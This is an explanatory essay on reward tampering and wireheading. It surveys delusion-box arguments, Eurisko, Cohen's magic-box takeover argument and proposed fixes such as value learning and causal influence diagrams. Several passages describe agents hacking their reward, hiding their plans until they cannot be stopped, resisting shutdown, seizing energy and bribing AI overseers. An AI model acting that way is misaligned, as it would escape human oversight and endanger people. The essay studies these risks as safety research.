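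The knowledge-seeking agent's goal also refers only to its own history, yet Ring and Orseau argue that it won't consistently use the box. For this agent, ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that could have produced what it has seen. An observation that some of those environments couldn't have produced rules them out and makes ρ(h) smaller. The agent's goal is to make ρ(h) as small as possible m steps from now, so it looks for actions whose results it can't foresee.

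Suppose eight equally likely environments remain, all containing a box. An experiment in the inner environment would have one result in four of them and a different result in the other four, so either result would leave four. Two more such experiments would leave one environment and reduce ρ(h) to an eighth of its starting value. If the agent instead programs the box to show a blue screen, it will see a blue screen in all eight environments, as it expected. This leaves ρ(h) unchanged and hides the observations that could have distinguished the environments.

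In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment but can't fake knowledge, because it already knows any information it would put in the environment. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

The argument covers only an idealised agent that already knows which environment it is in when it plans, although its utility still depends on ρ(h). Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but the argument doesn't cover that case. A learning agent might also try the box a few times to find out what it does.

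Even with these limits, the knowledge-seeker is a counterexample to the idea that an internal goal must detach an agent from the world. Its utility depends on its history, as the reward agent's does, but it can't produce the inputs it wants by writing them itself. An agent can write a 1 into its reward channel or add a bridge to its camera image, but it can't surprise itself with a message it has just written.

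### Noise and the repaired agent

However, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 work that restates the argument, points out that the knowledge-seeker's refusal depends on the box being unable to generate random observations. A box with a source of real randomness could supply endless surprises that taught the agent nothing. Orseau conceded a similar point in the interview with Muehlhauser. He said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, and that elsewhere it might stare forever at a television tuned to no channel, which one could well call self-delusion.

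Aslanides reproduced the problem by putting a square that emitted random observations next to the agent's starting point in a maze. Two versions of the knowledge-seeker, both of which value improbable observations, stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third version ignored the noise and explored the maze.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed that third version as the repair in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). The agent values an observation by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. If the agent knows a coin is fair, it can't predict the next toss, but seeing the toss won't change its beliefs about the coin, so the toss is worth nothing to it. Orseau and colleagues showed that this agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids traps it couldn't escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of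 actions it doesn't take.

The repaired agent explores only while its model leaves it something to learn. In one set of runs, Aslanides gave it a model in which each square might independently hold a dispenser. After 200 steps, it had visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable squares over 50 runs. With a model in which the location of a single dispenser was the only unknown, the average fell to 77.2%. Once the agent had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and moved at random.

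### Curiosity without safety

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best kind for building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, saw another advantage in its not needing a teacher to define its tasks through rewards. But both features are poor evidence of safety. Without a teacher, people have one less way to direct the agent, and the goal it was designed to pursue, −ρ(h), includes no term for people, so it doesn't penalize an experiment that hurts someone.

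Hibbard's more practical reservation was that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised. An agent designed to seek surprise is not useful to people who want a bridge built, so he tried to prevent self-delusion in agents with other goals by computing their utility from a learned model of the world.

A curious agent would also have the usual instrumental goals, because more resources and a longer working life would let it learn more. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a 2025 paper on AIXI-like agents, warns that even an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity may seek power. The repaired agent's avoidance of traps could lead it to seek power too, since it could learn nothing more after being switched off for good.

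## Would an agent that controls its own reward leave the world alone?

A reward agent that has set its own reward to the maximum can still reason and take in information, and what it does next matters more for safety than the cheating itself. If it does nothing further, its developers have lost a useful machine but nobody has come to harm. If it starts planning against anyone who might take the reward away, its goal about its own state has given it a reason to act on the world.

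### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argued for the harmless outcome in a tongue-in-cheek tweet. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* recounts how he proposed that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task "that is harder than hacking its reward function". The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Bach was countering Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He suggested that a machine clever enough to do that would see that it could alter itself instead and relax. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), smart machines similarly work out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

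At least one real program, Eurisko, has behaved a little like this. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes how Doug Lenat developed it in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule arose that searched the system for highly rated rules and listed itself as having proposed them, which earned it a high rating too.

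Neither episode hurt anyone. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that most known examples of reward hacking, where an AI scores well in a way its designers didn't want, are benign. But they argue that pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once the AI is capable enough. If they're right, the harmlessness of past cases is weak evidence about how the superintelligent machines in Bach's tweet would behave.

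The theorem also does not really apply to Bostrom's machine, because the machine wants paperclips, not reward. Like the robot that declined the blue screen, it would gain nothing by its own standards from tampering with its goal. The theorem can apply only to agents that want the reward itself. Even for them, the words "bother" and "harder" imply that effort counts against a plan, but a reward maximiser has no reason to avoid effort unless its designers penalise it or the effort delays the reward.

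### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

Building on Bach's idea, the researcher David Manheim argued in 2019 that an unsafe AI is far more likely to tamper with its reward than to find a less direct way to rearrange the world. Once it is smart enough to tamper, it has no need to become smarter, so hackable rewards act as at least a mild safety valve. Research that makes AI uninterested in tampering could remove this protection, and an AI might then reach human-level intelligence and start looking for loopholes in whatever objective it has. Manheim expected it to find some, because it is very hard to build a system that nobody can break, even if it is easy to build one that you can't break yourself. He concluded, more speculatively, that moderate progress in AI safety might be far more dangerous than very little.

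The computer engineer Wei Dai argued that a superintelligent AI that had hacked its reward would probably want to protect itself and the hacked signal from outsiders, including operators who might shut it down. It seemed to him that the AI could only be sure of this by taking over the universe and leaving no agents in it except those on its side. If the AI instead didn't want to protect itself, its builder would probably shut it down and try a different design, which would probably still be unsafe.

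Manheim replied that training has to produce a superintelligence first, and he wasn't sure that an AI built without safety in mind would ever find it easier to gain intelligence than to hack its reward. Dai accepted that this was a better claim than Bach's, but argued that because people want AIs that do useful things, developers will secure whatever channels their AIs are hacking, whether or not safety researchers help. This reply weakens Manheim's warning about safety research. It doesn't refute the idea of the valve, but it suggests that commercial pressure will eventually close it.

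### How the horizon affects self-defence

The other half of Dai's dilemma depends on how much a wireheaded agent would gain by defending itself. Suppose an agent has hacked its reward and gets 1 per step until somebody interrupts it, after which it gets nothing. Before each step's reward, there is a 1% chance of interruption. The agent collects the first reward with probability 0.99, the second with probability 0.99², and so on, so over n steps it expects

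0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ = 99 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This comes to about 9.5 of a possible 10 over 10 steps, but only about 99 of a possible million over a million steps, because somebody will almost certainly interrupt the agent within the first thousand steps.

Now suppose the agent has one chance, before the first step, to end the risk of interruption for good. If the attempt works, the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step, for a total of n. If it fails, people switch the agent off and it gets nothing. The attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by n is more than the total reward the agent expects without it.

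| Steps the agent cares about | Expected reward without self-defence | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 95% |
| 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The agent with the shortest horizon would need to be nearly sure of winning, while the agent with the longest would act even with a poor chance. The horizon also matters if self-defence is certain to work but uses up a step. If the agent gets no reward on that step and still faces the usual 1% risk, defending itself is worthwhile only if its horizon is at least 15 steps.

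A long horizon has this effect only if an interruption is likely to happen within it. If the risk were one in a billion per step, the million-step agent would expect a total reward of about 999,500 without defending itself, so defending itself would be worth the gamble only if the chance of success were above 99.95%. Designers could therefore make such an agent less inclined to fight by giving it a short horizon or good reason to believe that nobody will cut off its reward. Neither would stop it from taking a precaution that carried no risk and didn't reduce its reward.

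### An agent that behaves as if it wanted only to survive

Ring and Orseau reached a related result by adding mortality to their model of the delusion box. In this version, the agent's code sits in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. At each step the agent also proposes the code to run next, but the environment determines which code actually runs. Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged from the start and 0 otherwise.

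They show that the reward agent and the survival agent are equivalent in a simple special case. The code can be only the original agent or a "simpleton" that repeats a single action forever and makes the box show a reward of 0. The box can fake the reward without hiding information about the world. An optimal reward agent that already knows its environment will set the box to show 1, so it gets full reward as long as its original code runs. If the environment replaces it with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. The reward agent therefore gets 1 in exactly the cases where the survival agent does, and since both look equally far ahead, they behave identically.

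The choice of special case matters a great deal here, because the only alternative to the original code is a program that destroys the reward. The reward agent would not object to a change of code that left the box showing 1. Shutdown looks much more like the simpleton than like such a change, since a machine that is off collects no reward. But a reward agent might well accept a software update that a survival agent would resist.

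A drive to survive doesn't have to lead to conquest either. Ring and Orseau argue that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If a certain action repeatedly gets its code deleted for a step, the agent will eventually stop trying that action, even if it has since become safe. They also suggest that a goal-seeking agent might find a safe place to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a cruel dilemma, because watching for danger means letting in observations that it may fail to predict. All of these agents have a stake in what happens around them, but only some of their options involve attacking anyone.

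### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced reward agent would end up in conflict with people. The argument begins with what an agent can learn about where its reward comes from. Cohen explained the central thought experiment in a podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea). A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a ready-made model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

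Two theories fit everything the agent has seen so far. On the box theory, its reward is the number on the box. On the camera theory, its reward is the number the camera records. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models.) An agent convinced of the box theory would try to make the world better. But the agent can test the theories by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 1 and the reward is 1, then the box theory is false, and the agent has a reason to keep the paper where it is.

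The agent cannot rule out every theory like the camera one. Reward always arrives through some physical channel, so a theory that ties reward to the last part of that channel will fit whatever the agent observes. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an inability to separate the message from what it stands for. The agent may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and nothing it observes can refute this.

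The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a more everyday version. An agent rewarded when its camera detects a human smile might glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera and then eliminate people who could remove the photograph.

### Six assumptions

Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He also estimates how often each would fail among very advanced agents that plan for the long term and whose developers aren't trying to avoid the assumptions. He made these estimates optimistic on purpose, so they are closer to upper limits than to his real opinion.

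| Assumption | Cohen's estimate of the chance that it often fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| The agent has no large built-in bias against the camera theory | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
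| The agent can test the two theories cheaply | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| With enough options, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| The agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

Cohen gives a 10% chance that every one of these agents would break at least one assumption. His estimates for all the routes to survival he could think of, including laws that successfully ban such agents, add up to 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe.

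To support the assumption about hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each. The agent can do well only by working out what earns points in each new game. It must therefore be able to pursue a score deliberately, but this is weaker evidence that the score is what it ultimately wants. A person can spend an afternoon pursuing points in a game and then move on to other goals. Cohen replies that people have many innate desires that didn't come from reinforcement learning, so they are a poor guide to an agent trained only on reward. Experiments can partly answer whether real models want reward.

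The assumption about rational learning fails for some theoretical designs, such as Cohen's "pessimistic" agent. It might also fail for agents trained to stay close to human behaviour, a method developers already use for other reasons. Cohen expects such training to become much less useful once agents are better than people at most things. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about engineering rather than part of the argument.

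Cohen grants that a chess program would probably have a strong bias against the camera theory. "I get reward when I win at chess" is much simpler than a theory involving the Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. An agent that works in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera theory adds little complexity. Cohen adds that many advanced agents will probably build on pre-trained models of the world. But pre-training should also make the designers' intentions easier to represent, so it isn't obvious which theory it helps more.

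An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer camera theory, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. But the box theory would stay the same length, so enough such exceptions might make the camera theory too complicated for the agent to consider. Cohen thought this was worth researching.

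The argument also assumes that the agent can test the theories without giving up much reward. A chess program could hardly do this, since it can only move pieces. An agent with many options in the real world probably could, and Cohen notes that denying this means claiming that every test available to the agent would sacrifice a lot of reward. The assumption is doubtful for agents with short horizons, because a one-step test takes up a tenth of a 10-step horizon but only a millionth of a million-step one. It also fails for agents that stop learning after training, though Cohen expects most developers to find continual learning too valuable to give up.

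### From the camera to the world's energy

Even an agent that accepts the camera theory would have reason to keep using more energy to protect its reward. When an interviewer suggested that such an agent would need only a sealed room and a piece of paper, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. If the agent could use more energy to raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so, because nothing in its goal discourages using energy. The University of Oxford quotes him as saying that the agent can always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors". People need some of that energy to grow food, so the agent could harm them by outcompeting them for it, even if it didn't want to hurt them.

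This step relies on the assumptions about what is possible and who would win. The first assumption puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, but failing to prove that a takeover is impossible isn't much evidence that a given agent could manage one. When an interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, Cohen agreed that it is hard. He also accepts exceptions, including his own design for an agent that shares a sealed room with its operator for the length of an episode. The assumption about winning is nearly true by definition, because Cohen's essay is about agents capable enough to take over and makes no claim about "Einstein-level" ones.

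Whether an agent would fight humanity for more energy also depends on the odds. If its chance of keeping its reward is already within a millionth of certainty, further precautions can gain it at most a millionth of its possible reward. If the fight carried a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing everything, the agent would expect to lose more than it could gain. Cohen argues similarly that a secure agent wouldn't take its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. A reward agent would therefore start a conflict only if people were still a real threat to its reward or if it was almost certain to win. People who can switch the agent off are such a threat, so the danger is greatest before the agent is secure. Cohen expects it to do nothing noticeable during that time, because any sign of its plans would get it shut down.

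Using other AIs as guards might not help. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen imagined an advanced agent offering its AI overseers a deal in which a helper program takes over and gives all of them full reward forever. If the overseers want reward too, they have no reason to refuse. Two equally powerful agents could also share one comet-defence system and leave people out. This argument applies only to guards that are also long-term reward maximisers, not to automated oversight in general.

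### Settling for less

One commenter objected to Dai's scenario, arguing that an AI willing to hack its reward could more easily hack its own expectations. It could make itself predict a 100% chance of survival, and then it would have no need to take over the universe. Dai answered that the AI would judge that plan by its current expectations. The million-step agent in the interruption example could change its forecast to one million, but by its unedited forecast it would still collect only about 99. Removing the risk of interruption would bring in far more reward, so the agent would prefer that.

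The commenter accepted this for an agent that seizes an outside reward channel. An agent could still disable itself by accident. If it doesn't understand that it is part of its environment, it might notice that a number in some program goes up whenever its reward does, and change the number without realising that it is the program. This mistake seems less likely as agents come to understand themselves better.

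A limit on reward per step doesn't remove the motive for self-defence. Ring and Orseau's agent can never get more than 1 per step, and it still behaves like a survival agent. Such a limit does prevent one scenario on Yampolskiy's list, in which a machine converts the universe into memory to store an ever larger reward. A cap on total reward does more to weaken the motive for self-defence. If the agent in the interruption example could never collect more than 10, it would have no use for any reward after the tenth, and it would gamble on self-defence only with a 95% chance of success, however long its horizon.

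A cap doesn't stop an agent from wireheading, though. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward for satisfying simulated needs, with a provably capped total. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, still wireheaded in both tasks. They ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, even though solving it was the best strategy at every setting the researchers checked. Giving the agents a signal they could fill by themselves was worse than giving them no such signal, but a modest penalty for resetting it got them to do the task again. The agents behaved much as Bach predicted, but the experiment didn't test whether they would resist interruption. The penalty is also the kind of repair that Manheim worried about.

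### Discarding the machine and trying again

Lenat also repaired Eurisko, by moving the code that judged its results out of the part it could modify. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding or hardwiring the reward function is likely to work for early systems but backfire with superintelligent ones, which could break the protection or influence the people who maintain it. Dai's commenter suggested that builders might keep making wireheading harder until the AI kills one of them and wireheads itself, "hopefully without killing everyone else in the process".

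Discarding a wireheaded system works best if the wireheading is visible while people can still stop the system. A shortsighted agent might well wirehead openly at that stage, but an agent that looks further ahead would see that this leads to shutdown and would wait until people could no longer stop it.

By then, switching it off may not be enough. Cohen's essay describes an agent that covertly starts a helper program, which keeps securing the reward channel even if the original computer is off. Another commenter on Manheim's argument imagined an AI whose goal is to maximize the current in one of its own wires. Before burning itself out, it writes a second AI with the same goal for that wire. The second AI then retrieves the burnt-out circuit boards from the trash and devotes everything it can reach to protecting and powering them.

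### Satisfying cheap preferences

If the danger comes from what an agent stands to lose, developers could try to give it little reason to fight. In a 2026 Redwood Research proposal, Alex Mallen argued for doing this by satisfying AI preferences when that costs almost nothing. Mallen compares such preferences to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person as long as people can eat without lying or stealing.

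Mallen illustrates the mechanism with a story from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, in which an AI called Alex overthrows humanity. In Mallen's telling, Alex has reward-related drives that are easy to satisfy, and it sometimes evades its developers to satisfy them. The developers catch some of this and train against it, but that mostly teaches Alex to avoid what they can catch. After enough rounds they see no misbehaviour, and Alex takes over once it is confident of success.

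In Mallen's alternative version, the developers find out that Alex wouldn't swap a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of giving it 0. Unless they catch it undermining their control, they give it that reward after every task, plus a small bonus for good work. They deliver the reward by calculating the training update that a reward of 1 would produce, without applying the update to the model that people use. Alex then has little to gain from a takeover and a good deal to lose from getting caught. Like the agent with the 10-step horizon, it would need to be nearly sure of winning before it tried.

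Developers would set the payments by offering the AI trades on a sample of real tasks. If it gets caught, the outcome would be neutral, such as no payment. If no fixed payment is worth as much to the AI as a 99% chance of what it wants most, Mallen suggests a lottery for the largest payment available, which an AI that gets caught could not win. An AI that cooperates would win with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × its score on the task, so a score of 0.5 would give it a 99.5% chance.

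Mallen expects identifying the preferences to be the biggest obstacle. When he tried a version of the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation, with $5 more if it did the task well, and in the other it refused to choose. Mallen wasn't sure how much to trust these answers. The experiments also require preferences that developers can satisfy separately for each task. An AI's wish to have its weights stored permanently doesn't qualify, because developers will either store them or not, so they can't honestly try out different offers.

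Satisfied AIs might also do less work. Mallen thinks some extra training could fix this, and that satisfying an AI might improve work that people can't easily check. He points out that a hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less helpful when it is out of the trainer's sight or has found spilled food. An AI doing safety research that humans can't follow is like the dog out of the trainer's sight, and it might pay more attention to the research if it weren't preoccupied with its score.

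Mallen identifies ways a satisfied AI might still try to take over. It might have other preferences that are hard to satisfy, such as wanting to disable monitoring for its own sake. People elsewhere or in the future could also influence the AI through some of its preferences by offering it more than its developers do. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for AIs that want resources: training them to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so developers could often pay it not to rebel.

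An AI might also be very confident that it would win. A superintelligent AI could be right, while a weaker one could be wrong and try anyway. Mallen adds that the experiments may not reveal overconfidence, because an AI may treat the odds of an artificial lottery differently from its chances of succeeding at a difficult plan.

Finally, the AI might not believe that its developers will keep rewarding it. Developers strongly influence what an AI believes, so it has reason to suspect that they planted its memory of past rewards. It might also doubt them most when they will soon no longer need its trust. Mallen recommends that developers visibly honour their offers, even during the experiments, to make the promise more credible.

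## Goals computed from a model of the world

Rewarding an agent that wants reward doesn't change its goal. The main alternative is to give the agent a goal that faked inputs can't fulfil. Such an agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, then calculates utility from the model rather than from the observations. The robot that refused to hold a blue screen in front of its camera was an agent of this kind.

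### Dewey's value learners and Hibbard's models

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed *value learners*, agents that start with many candidate utility functions, a probability for each, and a rule for what counts as evidence that one of them is right. To rate a possible future, a value learner works out how probable each candidate would be given everything that happens in that future. It then averages the candidates' ratings of that future, weighted by those probabilities. *Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post, uses a sandwich-delivering drone to explain why the agent has to judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards. If the drone used only its current probabilities, it would gain nothing by finding out what the customer wants.

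The post describes a value learner's updates as an abstract process, not a physical one. The rule for weighing evidence fixes in advance which actions and observations can change the probabilities, so editing a memory chip won't give the agent an easier utility function unless the rule counts the edit as evidence. But the agent could still arrange misleading evidence.

Hibbard's proposal relies more directly on the model. An agent with a *model-based utility function* uses its record of actions and observations to infer how its environment works and what state the environment is in. The utility function refers to things in that inferred environment. Hibbard gave examples of such agents that choose not to delude themselves. A case with invented numbers shows why. An agent has to light a lamp each day by pressing one of two buttons. The working button changes at random overnight, and a sign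 in front of the agent's camera shows the right one 95% of the time. The agent can also use a delusion box to replace its camera image with a picture of a lit lamp.

If its utility is 1 whenever the camera shows a lit lamp, the agent expects 0.95 a day from honest work and 1 from the box, so it uses the box. If its utility is 1 whenever the lamp in its model is lit, it expects only 0.5 from the box, because the box hides the sign and the agent has to guess which button to press. A subtler program that pasted a lit lamp into the image but left the sign visible would give 0.95, the same as honest work.

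Hibbard also uses himself as an example. From his model of the world, he predicts that methamphetamine addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he avoids the drug because he values them now. His choice depends on judging that future by his present values, as well as on the model. An agent could have a utility function about real lamps and still be willing to replace it with one that is easier to satisfy.

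### Three agents that can edit themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would make that swap. With each action, the agent can choose any utility function or policy (the rule that picks its actions) to use from the next step on. This exaggerates what a real system could do, but an agent that doesn't make the swap when every change is available should also not make it when it has fewer options.

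In their example, a chess program is rewarded for winning and sends its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that changes its utility function to return 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that it wins 60% of its games now but would win 10% after the edit, because every move would then give the same utility. Whether it sends the command depends on which utility function it uses to score future games, and on whether it predicts that it will play them as it does now or as it would after the edit.

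| Agent | Scores future games by | Expects moves from | Value per game without the edit | Value per game with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either version of itself | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its edited self | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that making this edit is optimal by a hedonistic agent's own measure. Afterward, the agent might act only to survive and keep its perfect score, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent rates the options equally, so it may damage itself by accident. They also proved that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It can still make harmless edits,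 such as ones that speed up its calculations. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no edits, which left open what other optimal policies might do.

They concede that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly true by definition. The comparison is more informative about Omohundro's claim that capable systems will preserve their goals. That claim holds only for an agent that foresees the effects of editing itself and scores them by its present utility function. The proofs also assume that the agent knows the consequences of each edit and that an edit doesn't affect what the agent observes.

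A larger gap is that the theorem protects the utility function but not its inputs. A realistic chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives would not change that function, but it might still reprogram the chessboard to report wins.

### Reward as evidence

Designers still have to write the utility function. This is hard for a vague task such as making people happy, and even harder if the function takes its input from a neural network's internal state, which the designers may be unable to read. Reward is more convenient because people only have to give it in proportion to how satisfied they are. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep this convenience by having the agent treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function.

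An agent can fake evidence too. In one of their examples, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Probability | Value of the neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| The incorrect one | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses without tampering with its sensor, it expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. But it could also lose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the incorrect function gives losing a value of 1, so the agent would become certain that this function was right and would value its loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter show that, without a further constraint, this kind of learner rates every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

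Their constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s, where the state includes the condition of the sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives that state the value r. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that could follow,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every possible reward r

After an honest loss, both predictions give a reward of −1 a probability of 2/3 and a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3. With the rigged sensor, B makes a reward of 1 certain while C still gives it 1/3, so the constraint forbids the action. For the actions that remain, the value of an action a simplifies to

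V(a) = the sum over all s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and C(u) is the probability of utility function u before the reward arrives. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The agent can still learn, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs about the right utility function in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. The constraint is a version of a principle proposed in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which studied agents that steer what they learn about their values.

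Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. A reward agent always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward. For most parameter values, only honest settings passed the constrained agent's test.

The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, not longer plans. It also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensors are accurate. Designers could arrange this by fitting C to a few states where they know the sensors are accurate. Two such states were enough in the toy model, which had ten candidate utility functions, but Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this for a realistic range of candidates.

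### Drawing an agent's incentives

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares these and other repairs by drawing each as a *causal influence diagram*. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles are the other relevant variables. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

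A person who wants to stay dry can clean a window, look through it, and then decide whether to take an umbrella. Cleaning and the weather both affect the view, the view affects the decision, and the umbrella and the weather together determine whether the person stays dry.

In the diagram, the person can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of their decisions to a diamond. No arrow runs from a decision to the weather, so they have no reason to try to change it. The view does lie on such a path, but it affects dryness only through the person's own later decision. The only reason to influence something like this is to make it more informative, so the person gains by cleaning the window but not by painting a sun on it.

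A diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, and the actual effect could be zero.

### Two ways to tamper in a world of rocks and diamonds

The main example in the 2021 paper is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, so they intend to give 1 point for each diamond in the area and take away 1 for each rock.

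In one version, the grid stores how many points each object is worth. These values start out wrong, at +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The agent can flip the sign of either value by stepping on its tile, or correct both by stepping on a tile that represents the user. An ordinary reward maximiser makes both values +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *reward function tampering*, because the agent interferes with the rule that turns information into reward. Walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as tampering, because the designers were relying on that correction.

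In another version, the rule is fixed, but its only input is the agent's view, which covers four tiles above and to the right of the agent. A special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and the diamond stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent fills all four tiles with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. This is *input tampering*, in which the rule still works but receives false information. A self-driving car would do the same if it exploited a bug in its satellite navigation to appear to be at its destination.

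The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the grid. In reward function tampering, the agent earns it by changing the reward function instead. In input tampering, it changes the sensors, which alters the observations that determine its reward. A penalty for tampering would make these paths to reward less attractive without removing them. Most of the repairs in the 2021 paper remove a path by changing what the agent maximises.

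| Repair | What the agent maximises | Path removed | What an optimal agent does in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, with changes foreseen | Future states, scored by the present reward function | Later reward function → reward | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, with changes ignored | The same, planned as if the present function would guide all later actions | Also later reward function → later actions → reward | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
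| Direct learning | The reward function that the user intends | User's feedback → reward, except by informing the agent's actions | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Actual reward function → reward, except by informing the agent's actions | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and gathers them |
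| History-based reward | A score for the whole record of actions and observations | None, but the score can take the agent's tampering into account | Follows the one route that earns reward |
| Belief-based reward | A score for the agent's beliefs about the grid | Observation → reward, except through beliefs | Can be motivated to gather the real diamonds |

### What the repairs to the reward function assume

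Scoring the future by the current reward function goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. If the agent foresees how a new reward function would change its behaviour, it is the same as the realistic agent. Its only reason to care about the numbers in the grid is that they will guide its later actions, so it protects them even though they are wrong. An agent that ignores these changes in its behaviour has no reason to protect or alter the numbers, so the user can correct it. But it also won't guard a good reward function against accidents.

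Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function, because the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the reward function scores states of the world, not later reward functions. The design whose agent foresees changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

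Direct learning and the counterfactual method let the agent plan for future corrections. Both make the goal depend on something the agent can't influence, so feedback is useful only as information. An agent seeking that information might still behave badly, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

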